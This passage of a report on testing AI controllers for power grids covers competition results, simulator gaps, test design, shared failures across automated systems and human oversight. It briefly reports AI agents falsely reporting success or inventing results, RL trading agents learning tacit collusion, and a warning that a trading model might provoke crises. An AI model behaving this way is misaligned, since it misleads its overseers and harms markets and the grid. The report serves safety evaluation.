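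*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition for AI controllers of power grids. Each controller had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks that its developers had not seen. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied, and the developers did not know the test values in advance. A controller scored 0 for a week if the grid lasted as long as it would have without intervention, and 80 if it lasted the full week. It could earn up to 20 more for reducing costs.

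A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. In the first track, every controller failed to complete the same nine weeks, almost all in winter, when demand was high. In the second, every controller failed on the same seven weeks, all with renewable shares of 27% or 32%. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so the failures at 27% occurred in conditions the developers had prepared for.

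A program without machine learning came second in the renewables track, with 49 points. It simulated up to 200 useful switching actions and chose among them. The leading learned controllers also simulated their proposed actions before choosing one. An operator should therefore compare a learned controller both with dispatchers and with a simple program that uses the same simulator.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

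Recent controllers do very well on a small simulated grid and much less well on larger ones. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard set of tests, developed with French, British and German grid operators, and uses it to evaluate several common learning methods. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller to imitate a slower program that simulates every available switching action. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method known from board games that searches several moves ahead.

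| Study | Substations | Length of run | Share of the run completed by the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 | One month | 99% on average |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 36 or 118 | One month | 29% or less on average |
| Hassouna and colleagues | 118 | One week | 64% (median) |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | Four weeks | 98.4% on average |

These controllers mainly switched connections inside substations, which is cheaper than redispatch. In tests by Hassouna and colleagues and by Zetto and colleagues, the controllers did much better than leaving the grid alone. The grid in Hassouna and colleagues' tests typically lasted 19 hours with no action and four and a half days under their best controller.

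The percentages are hard to compare because the runs differ in length. Marchesini and colleagues' best result on one of the 118-substation grids was 28% of a month, or about eight days. That is longer than the 64% of a week in the table, which is about four and a half days, though the test conditions also differed.

Even a score of 98.4% would be unacceptable on a real grid. A run ends early when the simulated grid collapses, so if collapses came halfway through on average, that score would mean that about three runs in every hundred ended in collapse.

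The results for redispatch, which the example controller would use, are much worse. When Marchesini and colleagues let controllers change only the output of generators and batteries, none kept any of the four grids running for more than a quarter of the month on average. These controllers lacked the extra rules that had helped with switching, so better designs could probably improve on this. But a vendor's score on a switching test does not show that the product can do redispatch.

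### When the simulator is wrong

A controller can also learn the quirks of its simulator. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects a controller that cuts back solar output, car charging and heat pumps when a local grid is about to exceed its limits. The test used the layout of a real German grid but synthetic operating data, and the controller could observe only 10% of the connection points.

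With an accurate model of the grid, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, and realistic sensor noise barely changed this. The researchers then trained a controller on a model with random errors in the properties of the lines, typically of a few per cent, and tested it on the accurate model. The reduction fell to 79.6%, and the share of violations the system failed to detect rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

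Grid companies' records of their own lines often contain errors of this kind, so an operator who tests only for noisy readings could miss the larger problem. Before the example controller goes into shadow mode, engineers should test it on a second simulator, preferably one that a different team built, and on versions of the grid with altered line properties.

Some dangers do not appear in these simulators. In the Iberian blackout, the voltage collapse took less than half a minute, so it would fit inside one five-minute step. Zetto and colleagues found that controllers learned fastest when they received only the loads on the lines and no voltage readings. Leaving out voltage is reasonable in a test where overloaded lines are a common cause of collapse, but a controller without voltage readings would have been useless in Spain. Marchesini and colleagues add that real grids have hundreds or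 thousands of connection points, and that their tests use synthetic data and do not check every possible single failure, which the N−1 rule requires.

Tests of language-model agents have a similar gap. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reviewed several agents that run grid studies and found that they mostly lacked simulations of how the grid behaves from second to second after a disturbance. It warns that "a simulation that runs to completion does not establish stability". An agent could therefore finish a study and report success even though the grid it designed would fail.

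*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) guards against false reports of success with an evaluator that the agent cannot see, which recalculates the physics of each answer. The pilot covers the search for dangerous pairs of line outages on a 39-bus grid, which is planning work. *Grid-Agent* (2025) comes closer to control by using language models to detect violations and plan repairs, but it presents this work as exploratory.

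### From simulators to real control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is trying to bring such controllers closer to use in power grids, railways and air traffic control. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a page from the EU's research results service, the project has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. Some of its tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures and measure how well the system recovers.

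Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the project's two grid use cases concerns the move from simulation to real operation. It includes alerting the operator when the data is too limited for full autonomy. In February 2026 the project's coordinator, Bessa, said in *AINETUS* that the team planned to combine its software components on a computer system at RTE that April. This would test whether the components work together, but would not put them in control of the French grid.

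Other projects with utilities also only provide advice. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes a tool that the company is developing for the grid operator TenneT to suggest switching plans for the next day. VDE (2026) reports that GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, helps control room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid. Such projects can show whether staff find the advice useful, but when staff reject it, they have the same weakness as shadow mode.

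The dispatch agent in Xinchang did act on a real grid, but its published results are too thin to compare with simulator scores.

### Building the test set

Most decisions in an ordinary month of grid data are easy, so engineers have to add difficult cases. The table gives illustrative cases for the example controller, including some where the right response is to do nothing or ask for help.

| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
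|---|---|---|
| Rare weather | A cold, windless week with very high demand | Redispatch early, and ask for help before reaching the 60 MW running total |
| Bad sensor data | One line's reading stays at 70% while its neighbours' loads climb | Stop and report the reading |
| Unfamiliar layout | Two lines are out of service that were never out together in training | Ask for help |
| Attack | False readings make a healthy line look overloaded | Make no change and alert the dispatcher |
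| No action needed | A line reaches 95% for ten minutes, then demand falls as forecast | Do nothing |
| No adequate action | A line fails and no permitted redispatch can relieve its neighbours | Ask for help at once |

Test cases that need no action are important because active controllers can create their own problems. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 40,000 simulated grid failures by type. About 60% of failures under the two active controllers fell into a group in which many substations had changed from their original settings, compared with 10% of failures under no action. The changes did not necessarily cause the failures, since the active controllers also kept the grid running longer and had more time to make changes.

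Engineers should also check whether each test case has a solution. Lehna and colleagues found that losing one badly placed line led to a collapse whatever the controller did. The simulated opponent often attacked that line, and those attacks accounted for about a tenth of all failures. Such cases can't measure a controller's skill at redispatch, but they are a good test of whether it alerts operators that it needs help.

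The operator should keep part of the test set secret from the vendor. In the 2020 competition, one team scored ten points lower on new test weeks than on similar weeks for which it had received feedback. Every time a vendor sees its results and adjusts the controller, the test set becomes less useful, so the operator needs a supply of fresh cases. Attacks should also vary. The organisers of the 2021 competition randomised the timing and length of attacks so that controllers could not learn the pattern.

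### Measuring whether the controller recognises unfamiliar conditions

A controller that is about to fail does much less harm if it warns someone in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes how the 2021 competition tested this. Controllers could send an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used up one unit of a simulated operator's attention, which was limited to three units and recovered at 1.5 a day. An alarm counted only if it came roughly 10 to 60 minutes before a collapse, because later alarms would leave a person no time to study the problem and earlier ones were too vague to be useful. A controller lost 200 points if the network collapsed without a valid alarm.

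The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. One gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures and the other before four, so with either controller, dispatchers would have had no usable warning of at least three failures.

The organisers also found that valid warnings are harder to give as controllers improve. Their first, simple rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios when the controller did nothing, but in only 10 with a more capable controller. Adding a check on what would happen if another line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable controller solves the obvious problems, so the remaining failures are those a simple rule is least likely to predict.

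A separate program can instead predict whether a grid will survive under a controller's management. Lehna and colleagues trained one that was right 87% of the time. It did equally well on new scenarios, though these used the same grid. It was less reliable further ahead. When a collapse was 25 minutes away, its average estimate of the chance of survival was still 38%.

That accuracy would also be too low for a control room, because half of the test examples were failures and real failures are rare. If only one in 1,000 strained moments led to a collapse, and the program was right 87% of the time whether or not a collapse followed, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every correct one. Dispatchers would soon ignore it.

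An assessor should therefore report at least three numbers: how often the controller keeps acting when it is outside its envelope, how often it stops when it is inside, and how much warning it gives. Angelidis and colleagues recommend another measure, which compares the share of cases a system handles itself with its error rate on those cases. Suppose the example controller makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 4%. It then hands a dispatcher the 100 cases in which it has least confidence. If 30 of the mistakes are among them, the error rate on the other 900 falls to 1.1%. If only four are, the rate stays at 4%, which shows that the controller's low confidence gives no useful warning of mistakes.

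Developers can tune a warning system to the unfamiliar conditions they have thought of, so a fairer test withholds a whole category, such as all cases with two lines out of service, until the final assessment. The automatic stop should cover any condition that engineers can define in advance, such as an unlisted layout, so that stopping does not depend on the controller's confidence.

### Which results should send the controller back

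A failed test should send the controller back to the test that can reproduce the fault. The table gives typical examples.

| Test | What failure looks like | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Instructions become erratic on days with missing readings | Return the controller to its developers |
| Closed-loop simulation | Most of the improvement disappears on a second simulator | Have the developers retrain the controller, then start again from replay |
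| Real control hardware | Instructions arrive too late to help | Repeat the simulation with the delays that engineers measured |
| Fault injection | The controller keeps acting on frozen readings, or the fallback leaves the grid 20 MW short | Correct the fault and repeat the hardware tests |
| Shadow mode | Simulations show that the controller's choice would have overloaded a line, or it meets new conditions without raising an alarm | Add these cases to the test set and return to simulation |
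| Small live trial | The grid or other companies respond differently from the simulation | Return to shadow mode, correct the simulator and repeat the closed-loop tests |

The live trial should start with one pair of power stations and a few instructions a day, when the grid has plenty of spare capacity. It will be too short to reveal rare failures, but it gives engineers their first chance to compare the simulator's predictions with the effects of the controller's own instructions. They should record a prediction before each instruction. If the simulator predicts that a 20 MW shift will take 8 MW off a line but the shift takes off only 3 MW, there is a serious fault even though no limit was broken. The limits on the controller's actions rely on the same calculation, so the operator should stop the trial until engineers can explain the difference.

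## Testing how many automated systems behave together

A live trial shows how one controller behaves on a grid run mostly by people and older equipment. Later, the owners of batteries, solar plants and data centres may install their own AI systems, and a neighbouring operator may buy the same controller. Together, these systems could cause a blackout even if each is safe by itself.

The example controller's limits let it shift up to 120 MW in an hour, which adds at most 48 MW to a line with room for 50 MW. Suppose the neighbour's controller has the same limits and 10% of the power it shifts flows onto the same line. In the worst case it adds another 12 MW, bringing the total to 60 MW, and the grid no longer meets the N−1 rule. Both operators calculated correctly, but each assumed that the other's controller would shift nothing. Lowering the limit on each controller's running total from 60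 MW to 50 MW would bring the worst case back to 50 MW.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Several systems may fail at once for one shared reason, such as using the same model or data source. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. For example, if ten controllers use the same weather forecast and it misses a storm, all ten prepare for the wrong weather.

Systems can also cause trouble together when none of them has made an error. One battery that starts charging when power is cheap does no harm, but a thousand that start in the same second could overload a line. And systems can react to each other. If one trading program's sale lowers the price, which prompts another program to sell, the two form a feedback loop that neither developer built. Bianchi and colleagues meant this kind of direct interaction when they predicted that AI systems would become tightly coupled.

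Suppose each of ten controllers fails in 1% of trials, and the grid can cope with two failures at once but not three. If the failures are independent, the probability of three or more is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸

If ten controllers each fail independently in 1% of trials, three or more fail together about once in 8,800 trials. If a single shared cause produces every failure, all ten fail together once in 100 trials. Tests of a single controller cannot distinguish these two cases, because each controller fails 1% of the time in both.

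Most real groups probably fall in between. If only a tenth of each controller's failures come from the shared cause, three or more controllers fail together about once in 920 trials, almost ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The SEC and the US futures regulator reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

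At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule normally stops a large seller from swamping the market, because the program sells more slowly when trading volume is low.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program based its pace on trading volume, so it sold faster. If such trading triples the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a rule to sell 9% of volume raises sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

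The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But the disturbance had already spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A regulator watching those programs on an ordinary day would have seen the same behaviour without the crash. The selling program followed a fixed rule, and the regulators' explanation of the crash does not depend on AI.

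### The 2025 Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud computing company, had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in automation that keeps track of the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. AWS found that the cause was a hidden *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a design in which one program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program put the newest plan into effect. The copies work independently so that the service can survive the loss of one.

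That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair the damage, so staff had to do it by hand.

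DynamoDB had errors for nearly three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours in total because problems continued in other services that relied on it. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS attributes the fault to conventional automation, not AI. Testing a single copy would have missed it, because each copy worked as designed. Finding it would have required a test that slowed one copy while another kept working. A grid operator should run the same test if two controllers can send instructions to one power station, and should make the software check that each instruction is still current when it takes effect.

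### San Francisco's stalled driverless cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, as Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported. Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

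Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution. They had worked in smaller incidents, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*. Their weakness was that every car relied on the same group of people.

Such a shortage can appear suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 800 an hour, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, and after two hours a new request has to wait 40 minutes. A trial with a tenth as many cars would produce only 80 requests an hour in the same power cut, and the staff would cope easily.

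A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent. Mobile networks failed at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake.

As the power cut continued, Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then updated the fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts and let them make more decisions on their own. The change reduces the load on the shared queue but makes the fleet depend more on its shared software. If that software mishandles a certain kind of dark junction, every car may make the same mistake. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon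 University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, as they should, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power.

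Some of those controls count voltage dips and, after three in a minute, typically move the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Repeatedly reconnecting a power line and counting dips at a data centre are each sensible, but together they turned a routine fault into a large loss of demand.

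A sudden loss of demand leaves power stations producing too much, which raises the grid's frequency. It also raises the voltage, as in Spain. In 2024 the effects were small enough for operators to manage.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in northern Virginia, on the largest US grid, which PJM operates. After another routine fault, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to backup power (PJM, 2026). *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors detected the disturbance from Washington to Chicago. PJM kept the grid stable, but this was the third such event in two years, and one of its directors called this way of operating "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

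According to the reports, protective controls at the data centres caused the event, not AI, although some sites may have been running AI models. An engineer who designs such sites argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied designs from one campus to the next, so thousands of devices responded the same way.

Regulators had begun to act before the July event. In May, NERC issued an alert to grid companies. The draft alert, in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), lists seven actions, including yearly stability studies, tests before new sites go into service and devices that record how sites behave during faults. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end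 of the year, according to NERC (2026).

The proposed standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require large computing sites to stay connected through ordinary faults. New sites would have to comply from January 2027, and existing ones would generally have a year to adapt.

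### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several vendors helps only if their systems fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared errors in more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

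Models from the same developer, or with the same design, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. An operator who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore get fewer errors, but with a larger share of them common to both models.

This is indirect evidence about grid controllers, which are usually not language models. In a closer example, the 2020 power network competition, controllers from different teams all failed in the same nine test weeks. Buying controllers from three of those teams would have given the grid no extra protection in those weeks, though some of the weeks may have been impossible for any controller.

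Language-model agents can also pass errors to each other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical case in which a small flaw in how agents hand over tasks makes them plan the same work repeatedly until they strain the computer system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. An operator could test for this by planting one false result and counting how many agents act on it.

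### Experiments with markets and supply chains

In simulated markets, AI traders can learn behaviour that no test of a single trader would reveal. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) put several trading programs in the same market and let them learn by reinforcement. The programs learned to avoid competing hard, without communicating, and made higher profits than competition would allow. In some settings they did this by punishing rivals that traded aggressively, and in others they stopped trading aggressively after it gave them a few bad results early on.

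In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated stock market. The models followed their instructions consistently, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Such consistency, though useful in a single agent, could make a group more dangerous if thousands of customers gave their agents similar instructions.

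Researchers often study supply chains with the *beer game*, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery each order from the next firm in the chain. Deliveries take time, and each player sees only the orders they receive. In Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and this produced much larger swings in orders further up the chain. Players tended to forget the beer already on its way, so they ordered it again.

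The bullwhip ratio gives a rough idea of how automation could affect such a chain. If each of the four firms has a ratio of 1.5, orders at the far end vary about five times (1.5⁴) as much as customer demand. If one firm adopts an AI purchasing system that reacts more sharply, with a ratio of 2, the total rises to about seven. If all four adopt it, the total rises to 16. If all four instead adopt a system with a ratio of 1.1, the total falls to about 1.5.

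*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI agent trained to play one of the game's four roles. When the other players ordered the way people tend to, the agent did much better than a standard stock-control rule in the same role. This shows that one learned agent can help a badly run supply chain, but four such agents learning at the same time would need a separate test.

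### What financial authorities fear, and the case against

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and respond in the same way during a crisis, which would amplify price falls. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, raised related concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), including firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

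Retail brokers already depend largely on one model, since Claude powered nine of the ten AI agents that Finance Magnates counted. Their customers can still make different trades because they have different goals and give different instructions, but an outage or a faulty update could affect nearly all of them at once.

There is less evidence that similar strategies cause trouble, and ESMA's survey, despite its gaps, found little AI in algorithmic trading. The warnings are therefore more about a problem that could plausibly arise than one that has been measured.

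AI could also make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and copied other traders less. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they could follow the herd where that was the best strategy. The same model may therefore calm or unsettle a market, depending on its instructions.

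When many systems respond to a disturbance in the same way, they can do harm by adding to it or help by reducing it. In Albustami and Taha's simulations, plants spread a voltage cascade when they all disconnected, but nearly stopped it when they all adjusted their reactive power.

### Why a small trial can mislead

Even a response in the right direction can be harmful if too many systems make it. For example, batteries across a region might use the same AI product to relieve an overloaded line. Each battery's controller reads the line's load every minute and acts before it can see what the others have done. If every battery used it, they would together move 250 MW in response to a 100 MW overload, because the developer tuned the product for a grid where few others respond.

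| Share of batteries using the product | Combined response to a 100 MW overload | Error at the next reading | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 MW | 75 MW too high | The overload shrinks steadily |
| 40% | 100 MW | None | The problem is over |
| 60% | 150 MW | 50 MW too low | The load swings back and forth, then settles |
| 80% | 200 MW | 100 MW too low | The swings never stop |
| 100% | 250 MW | 150 MW too low | Each swing is larger than the last |

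A trial at 10% would succeed and one at 40% would look perfect, so extending the trend would suggest even better results at 80%. Other equipment on a real grid would reduce the swings and change the exact limits, but adding more of a helpful response can still make a system unstable.

The real cases follow the same pattern. Waymo's confirmation requests worked until a large fleet needed them at once. Data centre operators chose their protective settings when, according to POWER Magazine, the industry was too small to affect the grid noticeably.

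The share can also rise without any decision by the operator. A neighbouring operator may buy the same controller, or two vendors may switch to the same forecasting service. Last year's test results would then apply to a different mix of systems from the one now running.

### A procedure for testing the group

An operator can do most of this testing in simulation and then confirm the results with small steps on the real grid.

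1. **List what the systems share.** Engineers ask vendors, neighbouring operators and large customers which models, forecasts, communication links, cloud services and support staff their systems depend on. They also collect the settings that make equipment disconnect. NERC's alert asks grid planners to obtain such settings from data centres.
2. **Raise the share in steps.** The team simulates the same day with 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the relevant equipment under AI control. It includes equipment that belongs to other companies, using the vendors' real software where possible.
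3. **Vary the models.** At each share, the team compares a group of identical controllers with a mixed group. If the mixed group fails on the same days, buying from several vendors has not added much protection.
4. **Inject a common shock.** Every system receives the same bad forecast, loses the same communication link or sees three voltage dips within a minute. In other runs, engineers delay one controller while the rest continue, as in the AWS outage.
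5. **Measure the joint response.** The team records how much power moves in the same direction, how far the grid overshoots, how long it takes to settle, how many systems ask for help at once and how many fail together.

Engineers can use these measurements to spot trouble before it happens. In the battery example, a 100 MW overload leaves an error of 75 MW at a 10% share and 50 MW at 20%. A straight line through those two results reaches zero at 40% and a 100 MW error in the opposite direction at 80%, so engineers could predict the unstable share from two harmless tests. The prediction would fail if the batteries behaved differently at high shares, so the simulation should still cover those shares.

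Engineers also need to compare the number of joint failures with the number they would expect if controllers failed independently. Suppose each of ten controllers fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated shocks. If the failures were independent, three or more controllers would fail together in about one shock. If engineers find 11 such shocks, that is roughly what a shared cause behind a tenth of the failures would produce, and they should look for one before raising the share.

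On the real grid, the operator should not create a large shock on purpose. Ordinary events, such as a passing cloud that cuts solar output, already cause small shocks. After each increase in the share, engineers can check whether the systems' combined response to these events matches the simulation. If the grid overshoots more than the simulation predicted, they should reduce the share.

The hardest part is that many of the systems belong to someone else. The example operator can limit its own controller, but cannot order a battery owner to change software or a neighbour to reveal its settings. PJM's proposal suggests one remedy, making good performance during faults a condition of connecting to the grid. An operator could similarly require owners of large automated equipment to supply a testable copy of their software and report any model change before it takes effect.

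## Checking whether people can still step in

When an automated system does something that didn't show up in testing, the operator usually relies on dispatchers to step in, so their ability to do that needs testing too. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. Heavy workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken human review.

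### The time budget

A person can prevent harm only if there is enough time for four things:

notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm is irreversible

The last stage ends when the action takes effect, so it includes the time a power station takes to raise its output after a dispatcher orders it to. In the running example, the eight minutes dispatchers need might be three to notice a wrong instruction, two to understand it, one to decide and two to act.

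The table applies the budget to four situations. The overload and delivery figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Time available | Time people need | Who can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast electrical cascade | 24 seconds in Spain in 2025, from the Granada disconnection to the loss of the alternating-current lines to France | Minutes | Only automatic equipment |
| Slow overload | 20 minutes before the line disconnects | Eight minutes | Dispatchers, if they notice within 15 minutes |
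| Market fall | Under five minutes for the 5% fall in US share futures in 2010 | Often longer, because someone has to find the cause | An automatic pause first, then people |
| Delivery backlog | Three days, if a depot with room for 1,500 extra parcels receives 500 too many a day | One day, if staff check the count each morning | Depot staff |

In the two slower cases, people have enough time only if they notice the problem early. A depot manager who checks the count once a week could find the building already full.

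### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It developed slowly at first, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that people could have prevented it. The report traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio.

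| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's dispatchers have no alarm for it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails as well, and the computer staff do not tell the control room |
| 15:05 | The first major line disconnects after touching a tree |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
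| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | A dispatcher tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, which sets off the wider cascade |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have stopped |

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed silently. The company had no second alarm to report the failure, so its dispatchers took the silence to mean that all was well. Most of the control system was still collecting accurate readings, but the dispatchers did not know they needed to search through them.

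For 88 minutes, nobody in the control room showed clear signs of recognising the computer problem. One dispatcher's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the dispatcher may have added the entry later, and the investigators found no sign that he or she told colleagues. Meanwhile, neighbouring companies, the regional coordinator and a nuclear plant phoned with clues. The dispatchers rarely shared these with each other, and one concluded that the trouble was probably "somebody else's problem".

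The computer staff missed a chance to catch the failure earlier. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the dispatchers whether alarms were arriving.

At 15:42, about 24 minutes remained before the cascade. That would have been enough time for the dispatchers in the running example, but FirstEnergy's dispatchers were not ready to use it. They had learned on the job, without simulator training for emergencies. The company had no automatic system for cutting off customers to relieve the lines, and could disconnect few of them remotely. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but nobody tried to do this.

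AEP's staff noticed an overloaded line in time, but chose a remedy that was too slow. At 15:35 they asked for a reduction in scheduled power transfers, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. The line disconnected six minutes later. Analysis after the event showed that the reduction would have done little for that line anyway.

After the Sammis-Star power line disconnected, the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within seven minutes. The investigators wrote that people cannot stop a cascade of this kind once it starts.

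NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. An operator should similarly assume that the example controller or its alarms will eventually fail, and find out beforehand whether staff would notice and know what to do.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the people who supervise an automatic system may be badly prepared to take over from it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person gets less practice but has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

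Part of the problem is loss of practice. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who does nothing but monitor for long enough may become inexperienced again. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later staff would never acquire. The organization running the system should therefore separately test dispatchers who joined after the AI controller was installed and those who used to do its work.

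Supervisors also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who has been watching a controller may need similar time to catch up, so giving the controller more autonomy can lengthen the response time that was used to justify it. If catching up took 15 minutes, the eight-minute response in the running example would become 23 minutes, and a redispatch error that dispatchers can now reverse in time would overload the line before they could act.

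Watching more carefully is not a practical solution. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. They need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. At FirstEnergy, some of the paper charts that recorded grid conditions went flat when the servers failed, and there is no indication that any dispatcher noticed or reported it.

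An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a generator were gradually losing its ability to support the voltage, the example controller might keep the voltage normal by using other equipment until none was left. The dispatchers would then see a steady voltage followed by a sudden collapse. An alarm on how much of the other equipment the controller is using would warn them earlier than an alarm on voltage.

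Even people who have lost no skill can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations warns that approving suggestions can become a habit, but still says operators should have the final input.

### Evidence from people who supervise AI

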